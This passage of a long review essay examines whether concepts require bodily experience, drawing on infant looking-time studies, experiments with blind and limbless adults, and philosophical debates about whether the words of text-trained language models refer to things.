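Liu and colleagues tested this explanation on 152 three-month-olds who had no training. In one experiment, 20 babies watched a gloved hand reach over a barrier and touch a ball, which lit up and made a sound. After the barrier was removed, they looked for 15.4 seconds when the hand still took the curved path and 12.4 seconds when it went straight to the ball. Another 20 babies first saw the same curved reaches with the barrier out of the way, making the detour unnecessary. They showed a small preference for the straight reach, which suggests that the first group wasn't just attracted to curved movements.

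When the hand stopped short of the ball and the ball lit up half a second later, the babies no longer preferred the needless detour. They seem to have understood the reach as a way of making something happen, although they couldn't yet do it themselves. When the person simply picked up an object, they showed no clear preference if she wore a glove and a modest preference if her hand was bare. Most earlier experiments used mittened hands, which may have made three-month-olds look less capable than they are.

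Woo, Liu and Spelke (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, returned to Woodward's test with 117 babies of the same age. They noticed that because the person always reaches for the same toy in the same place, she might want either the bear or whatever is on the left. In their first experiment, 20 babies saw this ambiguous version and looked equally long, 22.0 seconds, at each kind of new reach. But when other babies saw a person reach for the same toy in two different places, they learned that she was after the toy. When she reached for the same place whatever was there, they learned that she was after the place. Babies drew no such conclusion from an arm that moved passively, which makes it less likely that they had just associated a hand with a toy.

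On this interpretation, a baby who looks equally at the two reaches may see that they have a purpose without knowing which one. Older babies assume that people usually reach for particular objects, and their own reaching may be one source of that assumption. If so, action makes them quicker to choose between explanations they could already consider. Because these experiments also measure looking time, novelty and familiarity could still affect the results, but the controls address the most obvious ways that could happen.

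### How much of each theory survives

The screen experiments count against Piaget's claim that babies must coordinate their own actions before they can have a concept of a lasting object, though less decisively than Baillargeon thought. The work of Woo, Liu and their colleagues is better evidence against a similar claim, that babies can't understand someone else's reach as having a goal until they can reach themselves. Neither rules out the broader view that concepts need action of some kind, because a three-month-old has been sucking, kicking and looking around since birth, and experimenters could not ethically prevent this.

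The comparison between wearing Velcro mittens and watching shows that action can change what a three-month-old understands. This is evidence against Mandler's claim that babies' own actions don't inform their concepts for the first five or six months. But babies don't ordinarily wear Velcro mittens, so Mandler could still be right about what normally happens at that age.

She would have more trouble denying that action contributes later in the first year. Van den Berg and Gredebäck report that six-month-olds are better at imagining an object turned round after handling it, but not after watching it. This fits Piaget's idea that a baby learns about the other side of a bottle by turning it, though mittens had no such effect on four-month-olds. In *Infant action understanding* (Chung, Filippi and Woodward, 2024), 80 nine-month-olds learned to use a tool either before or after a test of whether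 they understood someone else's goal. Training before the test helped, particularly for babies who had been worse at using one action to achieve another. Babies tested before training drew on the skill they already had.

Practice may help children acquire a concept sooner without being necessary for it. Experiments that last a few minutes or weeks can't show whether a child who missed the practice would eventually have acquired the same concept by watching. Studies of people who have never been able to see, or to use their hands, provide better evidence on that question.

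## What do people born without sight or without hands understand?

If a concept requires a certain kind of experience, nobody who has lacked that experience since birth should have the concept. A single person who has the concept without the experience refutes the requirement. The philosopher John Locke, for example, predicted that a blind person could learn to call marigolds yellow but might wrongly believe that "yellow" referred to their texture.

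Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, describe a blind four-year-old called Kelli, whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied. She knew that colours belong to physical objects and that people can perceive them only with their eyes. Blind adults know that red is closer to orange than to blue, and that staring is longer and more intense than peeking. So blind people clearly have some concepts of things they can't perceive, though it is less certain how detailed those concepts are and how people acquire them.

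### Sorting animals by name

Kim, Elli and Bedny tested 20 adults who had been blind from birth, 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and another 35 sighted people online. In one task, the blind and sighted participants in the laboratory sorted cards with the names of 30 animals, in Braille or in print, into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour. For each of the 435 pairs of animals, the researchers calculated the share of each group that had put both in the same pile. They then compared the groups' shares across all pairs to measure representational similarity, where 1 is a perfect match.

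| Sorted by | Blind group with sighted group | Average blind person with sighted group | Average sighted person with the other sighted people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.53 |

The first column has higher numbers because averaging removes much of the variation between individuals. The difference between the last two columns was small enough to be due to chance for shape, but very large for colour. Sighted people consistently put polar bears, sheep and swans in a white pile and pigs and flamingos in a pink one, while the blind group's sorting showed no such piles.

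Even when the blind and sighted groups broadly agreed, they differed over details. Fifteen of the 20 blind participants and 19 of the 20 sighted ones judged elephants to be bigger than rhinos. Both groups ranked elephants and rhinos as bigger than bears and cows, but only the sighted group consistently judged bears to be bigger than cows.

The blind and sighted groups agreed most about shape and least about colour, even though colour was easier to describe. Sighted participants described their colour piles in one or two words, and mostly the same words. Their descriptions of shape were long and varied, and often included features, such as having four legs, that fitted several piles. This counts against the obvious explanation that blind people remember what sighted people tell them, because they should then know most about whatever is easiest to describe.

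Kim and colleagues therefore propose that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that a robin is a bird can work out that it has feathers and wings. Colour is harder to infer, since polar bears, swans and sheep are all white but otherwise have little in common.

Participants' mistakes are the best evidence for this proposal. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, and 45% said the same of rhinos, as one would expect of land mammals. Just over half of the blind participants said that sharks have scales, as fish do, while three quarters of the sighted said skin. (Those who said scales were right, but shark scales are too fine to see easily.) When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted participants chose the parrot, while 63% of blind participants chose the giraffe,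 the only one that isn't a bird.

Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, object that people seldom describe colours, even though doing so may be easy. They searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles for the colours given to the same 30 animals. Only a quarter of these mentions gave the animal's usual colour. For 23 of the animals, the most frequent colour was an unusual one, as in "white elephant". Blind people may have failed to learn the animals' colours simply because nobody told them.

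This is a good reply to the argument from colour, but it doesn't explain the mistakes. Probably no one had told the participants that hippos have fur. Ostarek and colleagues also point out that a blind person must first learn what kind of animal something is, probably from other people's descriptions. She can't infer that an ostrich has feathers until she knows it is a bird. Kim, Elli and Bedny accept that language supplies this information, so the dispute is mainly about how much people add to it by reasoning.

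### Why a polar bear might be black

A person could memorise that bananas are yellow without understanding anything about colour. To test for understanding, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues compared about 20 blind adults with about 20 sighted adults in *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021). Their questions included what colour an object is, why it is that colour, and how likely two objects of the same type are to have the same colour, according to Indiana Public Media's *How Blind and Sighted People Understand Color* (2022).

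The groups sometimes disagreed on the first question, but gave very similar answers to the other two. One blind participant wrongly thought that polar bears were black, but gave a sensible explanation, that this would help them absorb heat and stay warm. Blind and sighted people also agreed that two stop signs are more likely than two cars to be the same colour. A stop sign's colour helps drivers recognise it, whereas a car works equally well in any colour. The groups also made similar judgements about objects they had never come across before, as Barratt reports for the British Psychological Society, so they couldn't have memorised those answers.

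To be wrong about the colour of polar bears, this participant must have been talking about polar bears and about colour. If "black" had meant a texture to this participant, as Locke feared, the remark about absorbing heat would have made little sense. So people can apparently refer to a property they have never perceived, even when their beliefs about which things have it differ from other people's.

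In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults to guess how many colours various manufactured objects have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit sweets and mild painkillers. In each pair, having many colours served the first object's purpose, for example by appealing to children or distinguishing flavours. Both groups guessed more colours for the first kind of object, by about the same amount. One blind participant explained that fairy-tale books are for children and that "colors grab a kid's attention", whereas a sighted participant recalled the books at home.

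However, blind people can know about colour without relying on it. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables accurately, but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision* compared similarity judgements and found that blind and sighted people agreed least about birds, such as a crow and a dove, which blind participants tended to rate as more alike. They agreed more about places, such as a swamp and a bay. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people blind from an early age also think of red as heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

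Sight is therefore not necessary for a concept of colour or of a crow, but it affects which features people rely on and how finely they distinguish similar things. The comparison needs care because sighted people also differ among themselves. Some blind participants in the 2019 study were indistinguishable from sighted ones when judging shape or size, though none were when sorting by colour.

### Recognising hand actions without having hands

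According to some theories, people recognise what someone else is doing by covertly imitating it. The brain of someone watching a guitarist, for example, would prepare the same finger movements and recognise them from having made them before. Mandler cited patients with apraxia against this idea. Unlike those patients, people born without arms never acquired the movements.

Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without upper limbs and 27 people with typical bodies. Participants watched an actress mime 20 actions, such as playing the guitar or cutting with scissors. The first clip of each action lasted a third of a second, and each later clip showed more of it, up to about two and a half seconds. Those born without upper limbs typically needed 4.3 clips to recognise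 an action, and the others 4.7. The people born without upper limbs were therefore at least as good at recognising the actions, even though they could not have performed them in the same way.

A second test used films that showed the actor only as 12 moving dots, which marked the head and main joints. Both groups typically recognised fewer hand and arm actions than other actions, but the gap was larger for people born without upper limbs. The table gives the median number of actions each group recognised.

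| Group | Hand and arm actions (out of 20) | Other actions, such as walking backwards (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Seven people born without upper limbs | 10 | 18 |
| 27 people with typical bodies | 14 | 17 |

The eighth participant, who also had no legs, did worse than the comparison group on both kinds of action. Nearly everyone recognised nearly all of the same hand and arm actions in ordinary films, so unfamiliarity with the actions does not explain the difference.

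Individuals varied considerably. In an earlier study of five of these people, three had particular trouble with dots that showed arm movements, but two did slightly better with arms than with legs, relative to typical participants. From those two, Vannuscorps and Caramazza concluded that vision alone could be enough even in such difficult conditions. They later noticed that about 30% of people with typical bodies would have an even larger advantage for arm actions, so the two might have done better still if they had arms. After adding three more participants, they revised their conclusion and now think that covert imitation is unnecessary for recognising familiar actions in plain view but may help when the view is poor, perhaps by keeping a movement in memory a little longer.

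The difficulty with dots could also come from a lack of visual practice. Most people see their own hands moving all day, so people without arms have missed a great deal of visual practice as well as motor practice. One participant had fully working hands a few centimetres below her shoulders, and only four of the eight had no hand or finger at all. The group is therefore better described as people who had never moved their arms and hands in the usual way than as people without hands.

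The four people without hands still had plenty of experience of acting. Vannuscorps and Caramazza cite research in which watching hand actions activated the brain areas that control the mouth and legs in people born without arms. A follower of Piaget could say that someone who picks up a cup with her toes has a scheme for grasping. The experiments are strong evidence that a person can recognise an action without having performed it with the same part of the body, but they are not evidence that someone who had never acted at all could do so.

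Studies of people born without hands do not establish how most people recognise actions. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* makes the same point about people born with facial paralysis, some of whom recognise expressions as well as other people do. They may have compensated by developing unusually efficient vision, while other people may still rely partly on imitation even though it isn't necessary.

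### Does reading "kick" involve the leg?

The case for the body's role in word meaning is based on experiments with typical people. The brain's motor areas roughly map the body, with different places for the leg, arm and face. *The time course of action and action-word comprehension in the human brain* explains that this makes action words a convenient test. If understanding "kick" involves preparing to kick, the word should activate the leg area, and "pick" should activate the arm area.

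*Effects of TMS on Different Stages of Motor and Non-Motor Verb Processing* describes a brain-scanning study by Olaf Hauk and colleagues in which people silently read words for actions of the face, arm or leg. The three kinds of word activated motor areas differently. This fits Barsalou's theory that thinking about an action partly re-enacts it. Later results have been less consistent. *Action/Verb processing* reports that areas for hand and leg movements overlapped in some studies, and that "hit" and "cut" activated different areas although both are hand actions.

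Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak looked for a similar effect in behaviour. People read sentences and moved a hand towards or away from their body to indicate that a sentence made sense. They responded faster if the movement matched the sentence, such as moving the hand towards themselves after "Art handed you the pen". The researchers called this the action-sentence compatibility effect. In the first experiment, with 35 people, the difference was 155 milliseconds, nearly 9% of the average response time of about 1,766 milliseconds.

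Glenberg and Kaschak later joined a large attempt to repeat the result. Morey, Kaschak and colleagues (2021), in *A pre-registered, multi-lab non-replication of the action-sentence compatibility effect (ACE)*, fixed their methods in advance and analysed data from 1,278 people in 18 laboratories. Participants held down a button while listening to a sentence and released it to respond. These are the average times, in milliseconds, before native English speakers released the button:

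| Sentence describes | Response towards the body | Response away from the body |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the listener | 1,928 | 1,929 |
| Movement away from the listener | 1,941 | 1,942 |

The two matching conditions add up to 3,870 (1,928 + 1,942), and so do the two mismatching ones (1,929 + 1,941), so the effect in these averages is exactly zero. In the statistical analysis, which allowed for differences between people and sentences, the effect for native speakers was within about half a percent of zero. None of the 18 laboratories found a reliable effect.

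*Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* questions how much this failure shows, because the procedure was complicated and the results within almost every laboratory formed two clusters. Some people were faster when the movement matched and others were slower, so the effects could cancel out in the average. But a theory that allows either effect needs to predict who will show each one, or almost any result would support it. Even a reliable effect might reveal little about understanding. *Sentence-based mental simulations* suggests that people could be reacting to a few words near the end, such as "to you", without simulating the whole event.

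Morey and colleagues caution that their result concerns one kind of experiment and does not address the brain scans. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza raise a different objection that also applies to the scans. They argue that a person may first understand "kick" in brain areas that don't represent movement, and that activity then spreads to the motor areas. Vannuscorps and Caramazza note that activity spreads this way in other cases. For example, a picture of an object automatically activates the sound of its name, though nobody thinks people need the name to recognise the object.

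In Mahon and Caramazza's theory, "grounding by interaction", concepts are still connected to the senses. Conceptual and sensorimotor areas are separate but exchange information when a task requires it. Barsalou, who opposes the theory, writes in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends* that Mahon thinks the mind must have something like a clutch, so that people can think without engaging their representations of the body and the world.

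Brain scans that show only which areas become active cannot settle this dispute, because researchers also need to know whether changing the activity changes understanding. Mollo, Pulvermüller and Hauk (2016), in *Movement priming of EEG/MEG brain responses for action-words*, said important questions about this were still unanswered, although many studies had found that words activate motor areas. Researchers can stimulate the motor cortex with a magnetic pulse, but the effects can spread to connected visual areas, which makes a change in performance hard to interpret. People born without arms provide some of the missing evidence. They can recognise mimed actions, which supports Mahon and Caramazza's view that understanding does not depend on the matching motor area, at least for familiar actions that people can see clearly.

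### How far these people resemble a text-trained model

A blind person who learned about colour from conversation has experience that a model trained only on text lacks. The participant who said that black fur would keep a polar bear warm had presumably felt the sun's warmth herself. She had also spent her life among people who could answer her questions and hand her things while they talked.

For many properties, another sense can replace the missing one. *Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* explains that blind people can learn the shape and size of small objects by touch. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, participants expressed concepts with silent gestures. Blind people gestured relatively less often than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for objects they could handle.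 The brain can also adapt. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, areas at the back of the brain that normally serve vision respond to language in people born blind, which may give these people extra capacity for understanding it.

Studies of people who lack one kind of experience can't show what would happen to someone who lacked every kind. No one has learned language without any sensing or acting, so no human case closely matches a model trained on text.

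Colour allows the fairest comparison, because neither touch nor hearing can detect it. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues put their questions about colourful objects to a version of GPT-4 that they say was trained only on text, but Xu and colleagues counted GPT-4 among the models that had also learned from images. Its answers correlated on average at about 0.5 with those of individual blind and sighted people, while blind people's answers correlated at 0.59 with the average answers of a sighted group. On the differences within each pair, such as how many more colours a fairy-tale book has than a manual, GPT-4 agreed with the blind group (0.60) but not reliably with the sighted group (0.23). This might be because the model and the blind participants had both learned about colour from language, though 30 pairs are too few to be confident.

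Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 reasons about why people make things colourful or draws on a much larger memory for text than people have. GPT-4 can give the colours of aardvarks (brown) and axolotls (pink), arbitrary facts of a kind on which blind and sighted people often disagree. Its explanations don't help decide between the two possibilities. When asked why it had chosen a certain number of colours for an instruction manual, its answer was that "most I've seen" have a base colour, an accent colour and black text. For the same manual, a blind participant reasoned that a single colour would make it easy to find among other booklets.

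## Can the words of a text-trained model refer to things?

GPT-4's explanation of its guess about instruction manuals included the phrase "most I've seen." The blind participant who answered the same question was certainly talking about manuals, and had probably held a few. It is less clear that GPT-4's words referred to anything. They might describe manuals perfectly but be connected to them only through the people who read the answer.

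According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, computational linguists debated this on Twitter in 2018, in a discussion that some people call the Semantics Megathread. In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) argued that nobody can learn meaning from form alone, where form means the marks or sounds of a language. Their best-known argument is a story about an octopus.

### The octopus on the telegraph line

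Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns. Once it can predict one islander's replies to the other, it cuts the cable and answers in that islander's place.

The octopus handles small talk well. When the other islander describes a catapult she has built for throwing coconuts, it can congratulate her, because earlier inventions got that response. But it couldn't build the catapult or pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, which are all she has, Bender and Koller think the octopus would have nothing useful to tell her.

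Applied to reference, the argument has four premises:

1. The octopus receives only form. The things the islanders talk about never reach it.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language. For Bender and Koller, this is what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns the world.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from only one of the two sides it connects.
4. A speaker's words refer to things only if the speaker has learned this relation.

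Therefore the octopus's words don't refer to anything, and neither do a text-trained model's. Bender and Koller themselves conclude that such a learner can't learn meaning. Their conclusion doesn't require the last premise, which is needed to get from what the octopus can learn to what its words refer to.

Bender and Koller put the islander's question about fending off a bear with sticks to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's chatbots can give reasonable advice. Their success doesn't refute the argument, because the octopus in the story had overheard only two people, while a chatbot's training text contains a great deal about bears. Good advice is also evidence of how a system uses words, and a system could give it even if its words referred to nothing.

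### Four objects on a square table

A learner may not need both sides of the relation, because one side might contain enough clues to work out the other.

Suppose a cup, a plate, a bowl and a jug stand at the corners of a square table. The octopus learns from the messages that the cup is next to the plate, the plate next to the bowl, the bowl next to the jug, and the jug next to the cup. Someone then shows it the table. It knows what "next to" means but does not know what any of the four objects looks like.

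There are 24 ways to assign four words to four objects. "Cup" could go at any of the four corners, and "plate" at either of the two corners beside it. After that, the other two words have only one place each. So 4 × 2 = 8 assignments fit everything the octopus has learned. Here are three of them.

| Assignment | North-west | North-east | South-east | South-west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | cup | plate | bowl | jug |
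| Mirrored | cup | jug | bowl | plate |
| Turned | jug | cup | plate | bowl |

If someone points to the north-west corner and says "cup", only the correct and mirrored assignments are left. If they then point to the north-east corner and say "plate", only the correct one is left, so these two anchors fix what all four words refer to. Pointing to the bowl instead of the plate would not help, because the bowl is opposite the cup in both the correct and the mirrored assignments.

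A less regular arrangement needs fewer anchors. If the distances between the objects were all different and the octopus knew them, only one assignment of words to objects would fit, so the octopus would need no pointing. Real vocabularies are probably irregular in this way, since "cup" has thousands of relations to other words that "jug" doesn't share. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick tested whether a few anchors are enough for real language models.

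But in the example, the octopus already knew what "next to" means. In a text, that phrase is one more string of letters, and so are "full" and "opposite". Suppose the cup stands opposite the bowl, and the name of each object on the table refers to whatever stands opposite that object, so that "the cup" refers to the bowl. Suppose too that "is full" means "stands opposite something full". Then "the cup is full" means that the bowl stands opposite something full, which is true exactly when the cup is full. With similar changes to the other words, every true sentence stays true and every false one stays false, however long the text is. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used a general version of this argument to show that a set of true sentences can't, by itself, determine what its words refer to.

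"Stands opposite something full" is a contrived meaning, and some philosophers reply that words refer by default to more natural properties. Whether or not that reply works, everything people have ever said can be reinterpreted in the same way. Since people's words do refer to cups, something besides the pattern of true sentences, such as people's history of dealing with cups, must usually help determine what the words refer to. The example is therefore good evidence that structure alone is not enough, but it doesn't show that a text-trained model has only structure.

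### Why vectors have the problem too

Coelho Mollo and Millière call the new version of Harnad's puzzle the vector grounding problem. A vector is the list of numbers that a network uses to represent a word or part of a word. Unlike the symbol G17, it isn't arbitrary, because training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. But similarity between vectors is a relation between representations, so one can still ask whether any of them is about something outside the network.

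Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's states and outputs have intrinsic meaning, meaning that doesn't depend on someone else's interpretation. If ants happen to trace the word "dog" in the sand, it means something only to a passer-by who can read. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that some text-trained models do have states and outputs with intrinsic meaning, but they don't claim that these models understand language or have minds.

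They reach referential grounding by elimination, asking of each of the five kinds of grounding whether it would connect a representation to the world.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to | What it leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | The system's own image of a dog, or its record of patting one | How the image or record came to be about dogs |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" | How those words came to be about anything |
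| Communicative | What the other person in a conversation means by "dog" | How that person's meaning reaches dogs |
| Epistemic | An entry about dogs in a database | How the entry came to be about dogs |
| Referential | Dogs | Nothing further, but a theory has to say what this connection is |

They make a partial exception for logical words like "and".

### Carrying information, and having the job of carrying it

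To explain what would connect a vector to dogs, Coelho Mollo and Millière set two conditions based on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state represents by its function.

The first is that a state has to carry information about something because the two are causally connected, as smoke carries information about fire. Cells in the visual part of the brain, for example, become active when there is an edge in view. The system also has to use the information, as an animal does when it relies on edges to find food, because every effect carries some information about its cause and most effects don't represent anything.

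The second is about history. Representations can be wrong, so there has to be a difference between a state doing its job and failing at it. Hearts have the job of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier animals survive, and a heart that stops pumping still has that job. Likewise, the brain's edge cells have the job of detecting edges because evolution selected them for it. When some drawings make people see the edges of a triangle that isn't there, these cells are active without an edge and so misrepresent what is in view.

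On this account, a text-trained model meets the information condition indirectly, because people's experience leaves traces in what they write. For example, the order of the clauses in Julius Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered" matches the order of the events. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore reject the premise that a learner with text has only one side of the relation, because form and meaning are not so easy to separate. They compare the model to a person who has never been near enriched uranium but can still think and talk about it, having learned about it from others.

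The history condition is harder to meet. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. It succeeds if it predicts the right token, whether or not the sentence is true. This training gives the model's states a function involving text, but it doesn't obviously give them one involving dogs or uranium.

Later training gives clearer support. Developers usually tune a model using people's judgements of its answers. Suppose a judge who cares only about accuracy compares two answers about where the Danube ends, and prefers the one naming the Black Sea to the one naming the Adriatic. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. Over many such comparisons, it strengthens the internal states that help the model give true answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that these states acquire the job of carrying information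 about rivers and seas. The model may still make mistakes, just as the edge cells do, because a state can have a job without always doing it well.

This also gives a reason to doubt the octopus argument's first premise. A model tuned in this way has received not only form but also people's verdicts on whether its answers are accurate. Although a verdict on an answer about a river doesn't give the model direct contact with the river, it depends partly on where the river goes.

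### Could prediction be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining alone sometimes gives a model's internal states the function of tracking things in the world. Each situation can be described in many ways, and a network that tracks the situation can predict many of these descriptions without memorising each one. Training to predict text therefore tends to favour states that track situations.

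Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. It received only lists of moves, never a board or the rules. Researchers found internal states that recorded whether each square was empty, held the current player's disc, or held the opponent's. When they altered these states so that one of the opponent's discs counted as the player's own, the network predicted moves that fit the altered board. So the network was using this information, and the researchers hadn't merely read it into the numbers.

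The experiment is good evidence that a network can recover hidden structure from sequences, but weaker evidence about reference. The lists of moves would be the same if the columns of the board ran from right to left, so they don't determine which side is which. Othello also has fixed rules and only 64 squares. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary text is much messier, and expect prediction alone to give states this kind of function only in limited domains.

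They accept a strange consequence of their account. If someone filled an untrained network with random numbers that happened to match those of a fully trained model, the two networks would give the same answers, but only the trained one's states would be about anything, because the other has no history of selection. This is awkward if reference is supposed to explain what a system can do now, but less so if reference depends partly on where a representation came from, so that a map matching Paris only by coincidence would not be a map of Paris.

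The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a model's words would gain meaning only through tuning, since models are already impressive after pretraining. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that how impressive a system is and whether it represents anything are separate questions. Even simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complicated system might produce impressive outputs without having any such states.

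On their view, a model doesn't need a camera or a robot's body to refer to things, and adding one doesn't guarantee that it will. Their example is SayCan, in which a language model breaks an instruction into steps for a robot to carry out. The robot's successes and failures don't change the language model, so they can't give its states new functions. In a later post on the Brains Blog, they single out newer robots whose training combines seeing, acting and succeeding. In such a robot, training may select a state because it helps the robot pick up a cup.

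A reader of that post, Wojciech Kryszak, objected that engineers also tune the controllers in ordinary machines until they work well. A heating controller would then seem to represent temperature. Perhaps the best reply is to accept this. If representing something doesn't require understanding it, a controller may have one very simple representation. But then reference would not set language models apart from heating controllers.

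### Whose connection to the world is it?

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts that training selects some internal states over others, but asks what it selects them for. (The journal issue is dated 2023, though the article cites work from 2026.) Frogs have fly detectors because frogs whose detectors fired at shadows went hungry, so the selection depended on the flies themselves. When a person rates a chatbot's answer, she compares it with what she believes, and the training procedure receives only her preference. Cojocariu concludes that training selects a model's states for producing text that people approve of, so the model's connection to the world derives from the rater's.

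The difference shows up when raters are wrong. If they believe that bats are blind, they will reward a model for saying so. Its states may then have the function of tracking what people believe about bats, and carry information about bats only to the extent that those beliefs are true. This is a difficulty for the argument from tuning, but a similar one arises for the frog. Its detector also fires at small pellets, and philosophers have long disputed whether it represents flies or just small dark moving things. If the frog's states represent something despite that dispute, the bat example alone can't show that a model's states represent nothing. Some tuning also doesn't rely on opinions. Developers train models to write programs that a computer then runs and checks, although this connects the model's states to how programs behave, not to bats.

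Cojocariu also points out that the frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves, whereas nothing in a language model changes when a fire goes out. He imagines settlers taking a model to Mars, which he compares to taking a map of Earth there. For the settlers, "outside" soon comes to mean somewhere deadly, but the model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text from Mars.

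The example shows that a model's information can be out of date, and that living among the things one talks about helps to correct it. But a map of Earth still represents Earth after the journey. Someone who had never left home could send the settlers the same bad advice in a letter, and the words would still refer to things on Earth. People also think about uranium, or about cities that no longer exist, without present contact with them. Reference therefore can't require direct contact for each word.

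Cojocariu also argues from the order in which children learn. A child encounters cats before learning the word "cat", and only later uses the word in general statements such as "cats are mammals". A model learns the general statements without encountering cats, and Cojocariu thinks no amount of text can make up for that. Blind people's use of colour words is a problem for the strictest version of this claim, since they can talk about red without ever having seen it. But they have experienced many other things, so their case is compatible with a weaker requirement, that some of a speaker's words must be connected to the speaker's own experience.

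Harnad defends that weaker requirement because he thinks a description like "horse with stripes" helps only someone who already has some directly grounded words. In his view, direct grounding requires sensorimotor capacity, the ability to recognise things and deal with them appropriately.

Coelho Mollo and Millière object to sensorimotor grounding on the grounds that connecting the word "cup" to an internal picture of a cup only connects one representation to another. That is a good criticism of a model that merely matches captions to photographs, but it doesn't fully answer Harnad, who wants a machine that can find an actual cup and drink from it. Harnad's argument is weaker where he claims that a system without such abilities can't refer to anything. Learning words from a dictionary does seem to require knowing some words already, but the uranium example suggests that people can refer to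 things they can't recognise. It leaves open whether a system that can't recognise anything could also refer to things.

Luciano Floridi, Yiyang Jia and Fernando Tohmé argued in 2025 that language models get around the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it. On their view, the models work with content that people have already grounded, so they can produce true statements without connecting words to the world themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the models depend on people, but they distinguish where a representation's meaning comes from and whether it has any. A person's thoughts about uranium also depend on other people, but they are still about uranium. Calling a model's meaning "borrowed" therefore doesn't settle the dispute, because critics still have to explain why borrowing gives a person meaning of her own but not a model.

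### Reference through a community

Another defence of reference relies on a word's links to other speakers, not on what the model has worked out about the world. Saul Kripke argued that a name can refer through a chain of speakers leading back to the person who first received it. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a physicist, which doesn't distinguish him from thousands of others. Their use of his name still refers to him because they got it from people who were already using it for him. General words may work similarly. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms.

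The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen applied this idea to language models in a 2024 paper. The strings in a model's training text have histories of use that connect them to elms and to Feynman. They argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer. They reject the premise that a speaker must have learned the relation between a word and its referent in order to refer with it. The octopus may be unable to pick out a coconut, but its word "coconut" came from islanders who were talking about coconuts.

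This also explains why the table with four objects doesn't rule out reference in text-trained models. Even if a model has no internal information that distinguishes the correct assignment from the mirrored one, its word "cup" could still refer to the cup because of where the word came from. Similarly, we can say that people who confuse left with right use the words wrongly only because "left" still means left when they use it.

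It is hard to say what counts as joining the community. A parrot that repeats "Feynman" probably isn't referring to anyone, though it also got the word from people. Kripke held that a speaker who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person as the people she learned it from. It is unclear whether a language model can have such an intention, or whether something weaker would be enough, such as using the name consistently and accepting corrections. A model that answers questions about Feynman and withdraws a false claim about him does much more with the name than a parrot. But someone who thinks intentions require a mind will first want evidence that the model has one.

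Words that a model makes up are a harder case. If a chatbot names an error in someone's program "the midnight bug", no earlier speaker has connected that name to anything. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald called this the novel reference problem in 2024. The name might come to refer to the error only when the user adopts it. But if it already referred to the error when the chatbot produced it, the chatbot must have done more than pass on other people's words.

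### What reference would leave open

In 2022, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill rejected the premise that meaning is a relation to something outside language. They argue that language models probably capture important parts of meaning because meaning comes from conceptual role. It follows that a model's training data and training task can't show whether it has meaning, so researchers have to examine how its states are related. Like other purely internal versions of this view, theirs is more useful for asking whether a model's concepts resemble ours than for explaining reference.

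Reference doesn't guarantee that a model's concepts resemble human ones. Putnam's word "elm" referred to elms, but his concept of an elm would have been little help to a forester. Even if a model's word "cup" refers to cups, the model might still represent cups as more similar to trophies than to mugs, or fail to infer that a cracked cup will leak.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more radically, that a model's internal states might represent things in ways that "need not line up neatly, or at all, with human concepts". Their reason is that training rewards a model for predicting text, pleasing raters or completing tasks, which is not much like how children learn. Such a mismatch is easier to imagine if a model's words refer to things through the language community's use of them, because that explanation applies to the words, while Coelho Mollo and Millière's own account begins with the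 internal states that produce them. A model's word "cup" could refer to cups because people use it that way, even if the state behind it groups cups with things that no person would put together.

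## How much of the perceived world can be learned from text?

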